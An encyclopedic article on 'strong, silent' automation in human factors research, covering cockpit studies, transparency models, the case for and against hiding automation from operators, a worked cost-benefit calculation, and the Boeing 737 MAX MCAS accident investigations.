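# Strong, silent automation: whether hiding what automation does harms the people who oversee it

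## What strong, silent automation is and what is claimed about it

Automation is machinery or software that does work a person would otherwise do. Most people use automatic functions they never watch, such as electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid. The Boeing 737 MAX also had a function that worked in the background, pushing the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, the sensor was wrong and the pilots could not tell what the function was doing. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

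Both functions act on their own authority and without informing the person in charge. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call such automation strong and silent. Many of them think this combination makes operators worse at their job. Others reply that some automation works best when nobody notices it, and that displays meant to help operators can hinder them. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "silent" and "transparent" each have more than one meaning.

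### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

The phrase comes from aviation. In the 1980s, airlines began flying aircraft whose computers could follow a whole route from a series of stored targets. Sarter (1997), in *'Strong and silent' machine agents*, observed that powerful automation had made operations more precise and efficient, as expected, but had also led to unexpected breakdowns in communication between people and machines. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, brought together interviews, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots and instructors described cockpit systems that were "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short".

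Strong automation has the authority to act, or to override the operator, without an instruction each time. That authority may come from the pilot, who selects a mode and lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, or from the manufacturer, who builds in a protection that activates regardless of what the pilot wants. Cockpit systems also change modes without a command from the pilot at that moment, because of earlier inputs, their own logic or the conditions they sense. Woods and Sarter call these indirect mode changes.

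Silent automation gives operators little or no usable feedback about its state, its actions and its next steps. Woods and Sarter define observability as how easily an operator can tell what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. They distinguish this from the mere presence of data on a display. The cockpits they studied showed the active mode in small annunciations on the main flight display, but one pilot still told them that changes could "always sneak in unless you stare at it". They judge a display by whether it helps people notice things they were not looking for. By that test, automation can be silent even when its displays are full of data, and adding another indicator does not necessarily make it less silent.

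Directability is how easily operators can change, limit or stop what automation is doing. Woods and Sarter complain that many designs only let operators leave the whole job to the machine or switch it off and take over, often while the situation is getting worse. An operator who can see that the machine is wrong, but can only respond by taking over completely, is not much better off for seeing it. This makes accidents harder to interpret, because a crew that fails to recover may have lacked information, control, or both.

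Earl Wiener of the University of Miami spent three years studying Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines, and published the results as *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989). The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft and had mixed feelings about what automation did to their workload and their errors. The study is the usual source for three questions, which appear under Wiener's name in the NASA slides *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*:

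- What is it doing now?
- What will it do next?
- Why did it do that?

They still serve as an informal test of observability. Woods and Sarter added to the list based on how pilots talked about incidents. Some additions concern directability ("How do I stop this machine from doing this?"), and one, "Stop interrupting me while I am busy", is a complaint about too much feedback.

When crews cannot answer such questions, they may experience an automation surprise, in which the autoflight system does something they did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Crews mostly noticed the problem from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the system acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew had gaps in their understanding of how it worked,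 and feedback was weak. Because weak feedback is only one of these conditions, a surprise is evidence of poor coordination between crew and machine, but does not by itself show how much the display contributed compared with other causes, such as short training.

### Two opposite meanings of "transparency"

Engineers use the word "transparent" in two contradictory senses, only one of which is the opposite of silent automation. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plant operation, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) distinguish the two. Seeing-into transparency means showing operators the automation's goals, workings and effects. Seeing-through transparency means making the automation unnoticeable, so that the operator deals directly with the task. The second sense is common in remote operation and network engineering. A person steering a distant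 robot arm should feel that they are handling the object itself, and a phone caller does not care which masts relay the call. Skraaning and colleagues would prefer to call the seeing-into kind "apparency", but human-factors researchers generally call it "transparency".

Automation can be opaque by design or because even its builders cannot follow how it works. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers translate the pilot's movements of the controls into movements of the wing and tail surfaces. Engineers can model that process completely, but they hide it because the pilot does not need it. A deep-learning system, by contrast, adjusts a very large number of internal values as it learns from examples, and the people who built it cannot follow how those values combine to produce a given output. Skraaning and colleagues attribute this opacity to the immaturity or complexity of the technology and do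 not count it as a design feature.

The distinction affects what can be done about silence. A designer who chose to hide a function can reveal it, and only has to decide what to display. But if the automation is opaque because it is complex, there may be no faithful account to display. Developers can offer a simplified stand-in for the model, an estimate of which inputs mattered most, or a picture of some part of its workings. Skraaning and colleagues call a system with this kind of partial view a translucent box, halfway between a glass box and a black box. The operator sees an approximation, which can be wrong.

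### Silence about operation and silence about failure

If ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, one side produces less lift, and the autopilot corrects for the imbalance. As the ice thickens, the autopilot corrects harder, and the aircraft appears to fly normally until the autopilot reaches its limit. The crew must then take over, without warning, an aircraft that is already in trouble. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control. To prevent it, they wanted an indication when the automation is having difficulty, when it is taking extreme action or nearing the limit of its authority, and when two agents are competing for the same control surface. They did not want a signal every time the autopilot acts, because they thought a tone at every small trim adjustment might well be too much.

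They accept automation that is silent about operation, meaning that it does not announce its normal actions. Their objection is to silence about failure, when the automation does not announce that it is faulty, misinformed or outside its limits. A system can be silent about operation without being silent about failure, like a household boiler that runs unnoticed for months but shows a fault code when the ignition fails. Boeing's engineers made the same distinction at one stage, when they considered a cockpit light for a failure of the 737 MAX function but none for its activation.

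Silence about failure is the harder of the two to remove, because a system can report only the failures it can detect. A program that relies on one broken sensor correctly calculates a response to a situation that does not exist, so it detects no error. Catching the error requires a second sensor or a person who can compare the reading with actual conditions. The person can do this only if the display shows which reading the automation is using, which is information about ordinary operation. A designer who shows only failures therefore has to be confident that the machine will detect its own failures.

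### What researchers measure

Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. In Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, each of these three levels builds on the one before, so a pilot who has not noticed a mode change cannot work out its consequences. Workload is the mental demand a task places on the operator. Transparency may raise or lower it. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), Chen, Procci and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, but to fall somewhat where the machine does a calculation that the operator would otherwise do mentally.

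The degree of automation is how much of the work, from sensing to deciding to acting, the automation takes over. A system that highlights a possible target has a low degree of automation, and one that also chooses the target, plans the route and flies it has a high one. Researchers have predicted that a higher degree improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. Automation can have a high degree without being strong. For example, software that works out a complete plan and then waits for approval does most of the planning but has no authority to act. Many laboratory studies use advisory software of this kind, so they test silent automation that isn't strong.

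Over-reliance is accepting automated advice or action that is wrong. The literature also calls this misuse, and calls rejecting correct advice disuse; the experiment *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) uses these terms. Chen and colleagues classify an operator's decisions the way psychologists classify the detection of faint signals: accepting correct advice is a hit, rejecting correct advice is a miss, accepting wrong advice is a false alarm, and rejecting wrong advice is a correct rejection. An operator who agrees with everything has a perfect hit rate but never catches an error, so a study that reports only how often people accepted advice, or how much they trusted it, has not shown that a display helped them. Chen and colleagues state explicitly that more transparency should not always increase trust. A good display should lower trust in an unreliable system.

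### The three levels of the SAT model

The same report by Chen and colleagues, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, introduced the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. SAT is a scheme for deciding what an interface should show about an agent, meaning a robot or software that plans and acts with some independence. The model borrows its three-part structure from Endsley.

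Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. For example, one control display for unmanned vehicles shows the proposed path as a dashed line on a map, which becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan.

Level 2 adds the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Chen and colleagues reproduce a design in which the size of each icon shows how soon that vehicle can reach the target, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. An operator who wonders why the software didn't choose the nearest vehicle can tell from that vehicle's icon that it lacks the right equipment.

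Level 3 covers the agent's predictions, including its chances of success, and its uncertainty about them. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display for a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. At this level the display adds the robot's predicted resource use and arrival time, and one version draws a halo around some icons to mark uncertain information.

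The levels correspond closely to Wiener's questions about what the automation is doing now, why, and what it will do next. Unlike Endsley's levels, they do not depend on one another, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only Levels 1 and 3. Level 3 also includes reliability and the likelihood of error, so a display that stops at Level 2 can show what the automation is doing and why without showing how likely it is to fail.

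Experimenters often use the levels to define their conditions, but the condition labels need careful reading. In the 2024 experiment, "low transparency" corresponded roughly to Level 1 and "high transparency" to all three levels together. Participants in the low condition still received information about how the software weighed its options, so the experiment compared less disclosure with more and had no silent condition. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues found insufficient evidence to say whether the model predicts performance.

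### Three strengths of the claim

Critics of silent automation do not always make clear how much they are claiming. It helps to separate three claims, because evidence against one may not count against another.

The existence claim is that some silent automation has caused harm. A single well-investigated accident can establish it. To refute it, someone would have to show that the operators in each case would have done no better with full information, for example by replaying the accidents in a simulator with an added display and finding that crews still lost the aircraft. The claim is modest and gives designers little guidance about the next system.

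The tendency claim is that silence usually degrades performance. Woods and Sarter come close to it when they write that giving machines more autonomy and authority without more observability leads to automation surprises. A body of experiments would count against the claim if it compared the same automation with and without feedback, over a range of tasks, and showed that operators did as well or better without it. The experiments would have to include failures of the automation, because silence may do no harm while everything works. Mixed results would not refute the claim, but its defenders would then have to state the conditions under which it holds. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) already reports results that hint at such conditions. It found benefits from transparency for automation of individual plant components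 but could not reproduce them for automation that carried out procedures.

The inherent-harm claim is that silence is harmful in itself, wherever it occurs. One clear counterexample would defeat it. Electronic stability control is the obvious candidate, since Skraaning and colleagues see little technical basis for designing it to show drivers its workings. A defender could answer that the claim was only ever meant to cover silence about failure, which is a narrower and more plausible claim. A defender could also argue that the harm exists but has not shown up yet, perhaps in drivers who have lost their feel for a slippery road. That reply is fair only if the defender also explains how the harm would appear, in crash records or in tests of driving skill; otherwise no observation could count against the claim. Woods and Sarter do not claim this much, and in their report they warn designers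 against nuisance alerts, excessive false alarms and signals that distract a crew from more serious work.

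## The theoretical case for showing operators what automation does, and the case for hiding it

People who supervise a machine usually know less about what is happening than people who do the work by hand. Researchers who want automation to show more of what it does argue that this gap leaves operators unprepared when something goes wrong. Those who want it to show less reply that keeping operators informed takes up the attention that automation should free.

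### Norman's argument from missing feedback

In the 1980s, critics often blamed accidents in high-risk industries on "overautomation". They argued that machines had taken over so much of the work that operators were losing their skills and no longer knew the state of the plant or aircraft. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) agreed that operators had become isolated, but in *The "Problem" of Automation* he blamed missing feedback, not the amount of automation. He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting, and it appeared in the society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1990.

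A person who controls equipment by hand acts, observes the result and corrects any error. Automation takes over that loop, and the person becomes a supervisor outside it. Critics of overautomation saw this removal itself as the harm. Norman thought a supervisor outside the loop could still be ready to step in, as long as they kept receiving information about the machine's work.

To tell the two explanations apart, Norman needed a case in which feedback was missing but nobody could blame automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The first officer did not realise this, partly because the captain rarely answered callouts anyway. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman describes the Cape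 Cod crash alongside two flights on which an autopilot compensated for a growing fault, a loss of engine power in one case and a fuel leak in the other. On all three flights, the crew got no feedback from the pilot or autopilot at the controls.

Norman then imagines a captain who hands control to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. Either way, the captain no longer has to fly. If one wing gradually becomes heavier, the first officer would probably mention that the corrections were growing, and the crew would look for the cause. The autopilot makes the same corrections without comment, so the crew discovers the problem by chance or when the autopilot can no longer correct for it.

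The thought experiment shows what a silent autopilot leaves out, but not how much difference a comment would make. Norman was planning a formal experiment on this but had not yet run it. The real cases come from accident and incident reports. When an autopilot silently corrects a fault and no harm follows, there is usually nothing to report, so these cases cannot show how often silence does harm.

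Norman thought the crews had the data they needed. The autopilots worked by moving the pilots' own controls, so during the fuel leak the control wheel slowly turned in front of the crew. The pilots noticed it only after the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the turned wheel despite having read the report of the original incident. Norman therefore wanted automation to point out trends, as a colleague would.

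Norman suggested that designers leave out feedback because the automation does not need it. An engineer asked to build a device that keeps an aircraft's wings level has finished once the device does so. Feedback matters only to the person who must cope when the device fails. Norman concluded that automation had reached an awkward intermediate stage, powerful enough to take over from people but not to handle every abnormality or report its own problems. He argued that it should become either less intelligent or more intelligent. In a later essay on automated cars, he wrote that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent.

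Norman acknowledged in the 1989 paper that the remedy would be difficult. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for a control wheel that turns too far, but the next problem would involve a different system and a different anomaly. Attempts at fuller feedback also tended to irritate operators as much as inform them, like a back-seat driver who second-guesses every action. Norman accepted that equipment that never failed and could handle every situation would need no feedback, because it would need no operator. The argument for showing operators what automation does therefore depends on how often the equipment meets something it cannot handle.

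### Machines that act correctly on a false picture

The autopilots in Norman's cases were dealing with growing physical faults, but automation can also do harm when nothing is wrong with the aircraft or plant it controls. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960; not the Earl Wiener of the cockpit studies), compares machines to the magic in folk tales and fiction, which grants requests literally. In one story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation after his son is killed by factory machinery. In Wiener's industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt from a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

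In these examples, the machine pursues the wrong purpose. In a 2024 commentary on the 737 MAX accidents, Sidney Dekker and David Woods apply the idea to a machine with the wrong facts. They call a machine literal-minded if it cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Such a machine's actions would be right if its model were correct.

Dekker and Woods conclude from this that the supervisor must be informed. Because the machine cannot detect the mismatch, someone else has to recognise that its behaviour does not suit the situation and redirect it. The supervisor, who has only been monitoring until then, must step into a situation that is already abnormal, which is difficult even with good information. If the automation is silent, the supervisor may not recognise the problem, and if it is hard to direct, the supervisor may not be able to correct it in time.

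Norbert Wiener compared a lack of information to ataxia and a lack of power to paralysis. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles but cannot stand, because the body sends back no information about its position. Similarly, people may have the power to stop a machine but lack the information they need to know when to use it. Wiener's point was that information matters as much as power. But people also need the power to act on the information they have, so the case for observability is incomplete without directability.

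Wiener also saw speed as an obstacle, since a driver may see the danger and brake but still hit the wall. He advised that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people should be quite sure beforehand that its purpose is the right one. A display cannot help an operator prevent a mistake that is over before they can read it. Antilock brakes, for example, adjust brake pressure within milliseconds. Lee and Seppelt observe in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that such automation can act too fast for an operator to monitor it and respond to its limits.

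A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt whether operators need a display. If a second sensor would expose the mismatch, fitting one may be cheaper and more reliable than informing a pilot. Dekker and Woods object that such fixes deal with one accident at a time, and that gaps between the model and the world will keep appearing for other reasons. They are right that designers cannot list every mismatch in advance. But their argument does not establish how often unforeseen mismatches occur, and a very rare fault may not justify a display that operators have to attend to on every shift.

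### The case for hiding

Operators who attend to the automation have less attention for the task. Skraaning and colleagues think that a radical seeing-into design for advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators. They cite a 2009 nuclear simulator experiment as showing that disclosure can distract people from their core work. A designer can often justify each display on its own, since each function could fail and information about it might then help. But the operator has to deal with all the displays together, and a designer who adds them one at a time may never notice how much attention they demand in total.

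Feedback can add to operators' work when they are already busiest. Lee and Seppelt describe "clumsy automation", which makes the easy parts of a job easier and the hard parts harder. For example, a flight management computer helps least when the crew is preparing to land, because pilots have to program it while flying the approach and talking to controllers. Similarly, if one fault affects several automatic functions, each with its own indicator, the operator receives the most information when there is the least time to read it. Lee and Seppelt warn that excessive or poorly presented feedback can cancel the benefit of automating the task.

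Information can also lead operators to act when they should not. Alarms are the clearest example. The US National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a study of air traffic control, describes a warning system that detects 99.9% of hazardous conditions and gives false alarms in 5.94% of safe ones. Suppose that one occasion in 1,000 is hazardous. The alarm will almost certainly sound then, but it will also sound on about 59 of the 999 safe occasions, so fewer than 2% of alarms will be real. An operator who obeys every alarm will mostly be responding when there is no hazard, and may miss a real one after learning to ignore them. In a laboratory study that the Council cites, people responded more slowly to true alarms as the share of alarms that were true fell from 75% to 25%.

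When a function is very reliable, displaying what it does has little benefit to weigh against these drawbacks. Skraaning and colleagues accept that some functions, such as fly-by-wire controls and electronic stability control, may be robust enough to hide entirely from the user. On this view, hiding them is itself a benefit, because a driver in a skid can keep looking at the road.

Skraaning and colleagues hold to this view even after the 737 MAX accidents, which they treat as a warning about seeing-through design, not a refutation of it. Boeing had wrongly presumed that the function was fail-safe and would never require the pilots to intervene. Skraaning and colleagues ask, without answering, whether the function might have been safe to hide if it had required consistent readings from several sensors, if maintenance had been less prone to error, and if the rest of the cockpit had not overloaded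 the crew. Their question shifts the debate from whether automation should be silent to what evidence a designer would need before relying on silence.

The overload argument is weaker where designers can deliver information without taking the operator's eyes off the task. Lee and Seppelt report a study in which pilots detected 83% of automatic mode changes with visual alerts and all of them with a vibration on the wrist. The vibration did not interfere with visual tasks the pilots were doing at the same time. It could signal that something had changed, but not convey a complicated explanation. So how much attention a piece of information takes depends on how it is delivered.

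Withholding warnings can also cause harm. The National Research Council describes wind-shear warning software on a DC-9 that became less sensitive while the wing flaps were moving, to avoid nuisance alarms. In 1994, at Charlotte, North Carolina, this reduced sensitivity kept the warning from sounding when the crew needed it, during a severe microburst, a sudden downdraught that can force an aircraft into the ground.

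### The translucent option

The translucent box, with its partial view of the automation, is a compromise between disclosure and concealment. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three depths of understanding:

- **Full comprehension:** operators understand in depth how the automation works.
- **Attainable comprehension:** operators have the means to form a simplified rationale for what otherwise opaque automation decides and does.
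- **Minimal comprehension:** the automation appears invisible to them.

Translucent design tells people only what they need to know and aims for a level of understanding they can reach. Skraaning and colleagues expect it to matter most for opaque learning systems. They found no existing method for designing a translucent system, but suggest starting from familiar relationships, such as the one between a rider and a horse. A rider can roughly predict what the horse will do and tell when it is uneasy without understanding its nervous system.

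It is hard to decide what operators need to know. For foreseeable problems, a designer can choose a few indicators to display, such as how close an autopilot is to the limit of its authority. But the case for having a supervisor rests largely on problems that nobody foresaw, and the designer may leave out the one detail that would have revealed such a problem. Operators could instead choose for themselves, but *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found that those who could choose their own level of transparency used automated advice no more accurately than those with a fixed level.

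Skraaning and colleagues state that there is "no existing guidance" for choosing between seeing-into and seeing-through design, and little for applying either. They name bad reasons for a choice, including short-term savings, fashion, operators' preferences and designers' pride. They recommend basing the choice on realistic tests with people in the loop, and in 2020 they knew of no analytical method that could replace such tests. Skraaning and Jamieson's mixed simulator results also suggest that a general rule may be hard to find.

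### Can experiments test "strong and silent"?

Reliance on testing led to a sharp exchange about the phrase "strong, silent". Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson had published a classification of automation failures, hoping that experimenters would use it to stage more realistic ones. The commentary by Dekker and Woods was one of fifteen responses. In their rejoinder, Skraaning and Jamieson agree with much of what the two say about the 737 MAX and share their irritation with designers who define "the automation" so narrowly that a bad sensor does not count as a failure of it. But they compare reading the literature on strong, silent and literal-minded machines to a burst of blood sugar that soon leaves one hungry, and complain that its good stories are followed by a "lingering doubt" that its concepts are "amenable to experimental testing".

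Dekker and Woods describe observability in terms of how smoothly supervisors can answer Earl Wiener's questions. If researchers call a system silent because its operators could not answer those questions, they cannot then use its silence to explain the operators' confusion, since both would be the same observation. To avoid this circular reasoning, an experimenter has to define silence by what the interface presents, before anyone uses it, and then measure what operators understand and do.

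Dekker and Woods instead want to use the concept to manage risk. They present misbehaviour by strong, silent and hard-to-direct automation as a general risk, which industries wrongly treat as a series of unrelated design mistakes. They want every organisation that deploys high-authority automation to make it a top-level failure mode in its risk analyses, testing programmes and assurance processes. The category can be useful without being an experimental variable, because a safety team that has it on a checklist will at least ask what happens if the automation is wrong and nobody can tell. But the team cannot learn from the checklist whether a particular display would help, which Skraaning and Jamieson want to test experimentally.

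Experimenters have seldom staged the kind of failure Dekker and Woods have in mind. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review by Kanaan and Donmez of 164 studies of automated driving. Only two used systemic failures, which include automation acting on faulty sensor data or operating outside the conditions it was built for. Shayne Loft, another commentator, concedes that most laboratory participants, including Loft's own, face a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they have little chance to learn, as a pilot would, when the automation is likely to be wrong. None of the fifteen commentaries defended these practices.

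The doubt about testability therefore applies to how the concept has been worded, but not to the underlying idea. An experimenter could give the same automation a plausible but false sensor reading, show its inputs to some operators and hide them from others, and give half of each group an easy way to override it. If the display helped only the operators who had the override, the experiment would separate the effects of observability and directability, which accidents seldom do. Skraaning and Jamieson were already using realistic simulators to study how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures.

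### When showing pays: a worked example

A simple calculation can show what the choice between showing and hiding depends on, but only testing can supply real values. The calculation below is this reference's own illustration and uses invented numbers. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* took a similar approach earlier, using expected values to analyze whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Its analysis combines the prior chance of a failure, the chances of misses and false alarms, and the gains and losses from right and wrong decisions.

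Showing operators what the automation does pays when

p(r1 − r0)L > c + fH

The left side is the expected loss that the display prevents in an hour of operation, and the right side is the loss it causes in that hour.

- p is the chance that the automation misbehaves in a given hour.
- r0 is the chance that the operator recovers without the display, and r1 the chance with it.
- L is the loss if the operator does not recover.
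- c is the hourly cost of the attention the display takes.
- f is the hourly rate of mistaken interventions that the display causes, and H is the average harm from each, so fH is the hourly harm from such mistakes.

Suppose that the automation misbehaves once in 100,000 hours, that a display of what it is doing raises the chance of recovery by 0.4, and that a failure to recover does 1,000,000 units of harm. The display then prevents an average of 0.00001 × 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 4 units of harm an hour. If the attention it takes up and the mistaken interventions it prompts together do 1.5 units of harm an hour, it is better to show the display. If the automation misbehaves a hundred times less often, the display prevents only 0.04 units an hour, and it is better to hide it.

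| Case | p per hour | r1 − r0 | Hourly benefit | Hourly cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional misbehaviour | 0.00001 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.5 | Show |
| Very rare misbehaviour | 0.0000001 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.5 | Hide |
| Nobody can recover in time | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | Hide |

In the last case, showing operators the misbehaviour has no benefit, however large the loss. Norbert Wiener feared one such situation, in which the machine has finished before anyone can act. Another arises when operators can see the fault but have no effective way to correct it. Hiding is then the better choice, but it does not make the automation safe. The expected loss remains, and the designer has to reduce it by making the misbehaviour rarer or less damaging, or by giving operators a control that works.

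A limited, translucent display can do better than a full one. Suppose a signal appears only when the automation is near its limits, and raises the chance of recovery by 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the full display, but imposes a burden of only 0.2 units an hour. If the automation misbehaves occasionally, the signal's net benefit is 2.8 units, against 2.5 for the full display. If it misbehaves very rarely, hiding is still better than showing the signal, but only by 0.17 units, compared with 1.46 for the full display. This assumes that the automation can detect when it is near its limits. If it can't, the signal never appears and doesn't improve recovery.

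With the original figures, hiding the function becomes the worse choice when p exceeds 0.00000375, or about one misbehaviour in 267,000 hours. A designer can estimate the cost of a display from trials with operators, but may have to estimate p for events too rare to observe. Suppose the designer considers only the software, finds that it fails once in 10 million hours, and hides the function. If the sensor feeding the software gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, the true value of p is about a hundred times higher. The designer expects to save 1.46 units an hour by hiding the function but instead loses about 2.5. The estimate of p was too low because the designer did not count the sensor as part of "the automation", the habit that Dekker and Woods criticise.

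Doubt about p matters more when the possible loss is larger. Suppose the designer thinks p is probably 0.0000001 but could be 0.00001. If the loss would be 1,000,000, showing operators what the automation does is worthwhile only if the chance that the higher figure is correct exceeds about 37%. If the loss would be 10,000,000, that threshold falls to about 3%.

A record without misbehavior is conclusive only if it is long. If a system has run for N hours without misbehaving, the usual 95% upper limit on its hourly rate of misbehavior is about 3/N. To rule out a rate above the break-even point in the original example, the designer would need about 800,000 hours without misbehavior, under conditions that match those in service.

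## Accident and incident investigations

A designer who hides a function must assume either that it will rarely go wrong or that its operators will recover when it does. Boeing relied mainly on pilots to recover from failures of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the function behind the 737 MAX accidents. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, gives the most detailed account of MCAS in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the first crash.

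### How MCAS worked

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Boeing's tests indicated that these engines would make the control column feel too light as the nose rose towards a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. US certification rules do not allow this. MCAS corrected the problem by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It also made the aircraft handle so much like the previous model that pilots moving to the MAX needed no simulator training.

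MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) was too high. A vane on each side of the nose measures this angle, but MCAS used only the one on the same side as the flight computer in charge of that flight.

Pilots could respond by pulling back on the control column, using switches on the control wheel to move the stabiliser back (electric trim), or cutting power to the stabiliser's motor and turning a wheel by hand. On other 737s, pulling back on the column also stops the motor from driving the nose down. Boeing disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back. Electric trim interrupted MCAS, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch, and could keep doing so as long as the vane gave a high reading.

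Boeing first limited each MCAS activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. After flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, out of 4.2 available nose-down. Two uncorrected activations could then move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Boeing's pilots had tried a false activation in a simulator, but only at 0.6 degrees and never repeatedly. They discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that a crew would fully correct each one.

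Because of that assumption, Boeing classed a false activation as a "Major" hazard, which did not require the fault analyses that might have exposed the reliance on one vane. KNKT roughly estimated, from a single failure, that a vane fails once per million hours. That would be rare enough for a Major hazard, which is limited to one occurrence per 100,000 hours, but not for a "Hazardous" one, which is limited to one per 10 million. Boeing's larger error was therefore its prediction of how pilots would respond to a vane failure.

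Boeing also proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the training on differences between models, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered any malfunction. Boeing had a commercial reason too. According to Boeing meeting minutes quoted by Skraaning and colleagues, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The failure light that Boeing had once considered became part of a general indicator for the speed trim system, which included MCAS.

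A different alert could have warned pilots that the vanes disagreed. It had been standard on new 737s of the previous generation since 2006, and Boeing intended it to be standard on the MAX. But the delivered software activated it only for the roughly 20% of airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so its crews did not have this alert.

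### Two crews with the same faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement, which a repair shop had probably miscalibrated, read about 21 degrees too high, and two crews flew with it.

The first crew left for Jakarta that evening. At lift-off the captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall, and messages then showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings differed. The captain gave control to the first officer, compared the instruments and found that those on the captain's side were wrong. After the crew raised the flaps, the nose dropped repeatedly. The first officer said that the aircraft was "too heavy to hold back", and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that it was diving. The captain cut power to the stabiliser motor. When the captain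 restored power during a checklist, the nose dropped again, so the captain cut it again and left it off. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

These pilots stopped MCAS without knowing that it existed, but they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and MCAS activated 12 times in that period. They had the advantage that the engineer had told the captain about the new vane and that a third pilot was there to watch the flight path. MCAS was also not completely silent, because a large wheel beside each pilot turns whenever the stabiliser moves, but the noise of the shaking column may have masked the sound.

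The captain's written report mentioned the disagreeing instruments and a warning light, but not the shaking column or the use of the cutout switches. Maintenance staff in Jakarta tested and cleaned the air pressure lines and released the aircraft. KNKT concluded that a working disagreement alert would probably have changed the maintenance work. The crew would most likely have reported the alert, and the maintenance procedure for it required a check of the vane readings, which would have revealed the error. The alert might therefore have prevented the accident through the maintenance staff, even if it had not changed what the pilots did.

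The next morning another crew took off as flight 610 and got the same warnings. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for about 10 seconds. They extended the flaps again, which keeps MCAS from acting, and later retracted them. Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times, and the captain held the aircraft near 5,000 feet by repeatedly trimming the nose back up. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and read through it, and air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes.

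The captain then handed over control without mentioning the constant trimming. The first officer used the trim switches in bursts of one to four seconds, too short to counteract MCAS. The pull needed on the column rose to 103 pounds, above the 75 that US rules allow even briefly. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the handover, killing all 189 people on board.

Norman supposed that a human pilot, unlike an autopilot, would probably mention that the corrections were growing. On this flight the captain made repeated corrections without mentioning them. KNKT could not determine why. The captain may have been too busy, may not have realised how much trimming was going on, or may have thought the need for trimming was obvious. A person under heavy workload can evidently leave a colleague as uninformed as a silent machine would.

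The recordings also show why Boeing's prediction failed. The captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first acted, within the three seconds that Boeing had assumed, but did not use electric trim until MCAS had finished its 10-second push. The pilots were responding to the growing weight of the column, and did not know that something was moving the stabiliser. Existing procedures included a checklist for a "runaway" stabiliser, but a runaway usually means continuous movement. MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently, and stopped whenever the pilots trimmed, so it did not look like a runaway.

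### A crew that had been told about MCAS

Boeing sent operators a bulletin on 6 November 2018, eight days after the crash. It told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser checklist if a faulty vane made the nose drop. The bulletin did not mention MCAS, but Boeing described the system to airlines in a separate message a few days later. By the second accident, airlines had information about MCAS, but the aircraft's software was unchanged.

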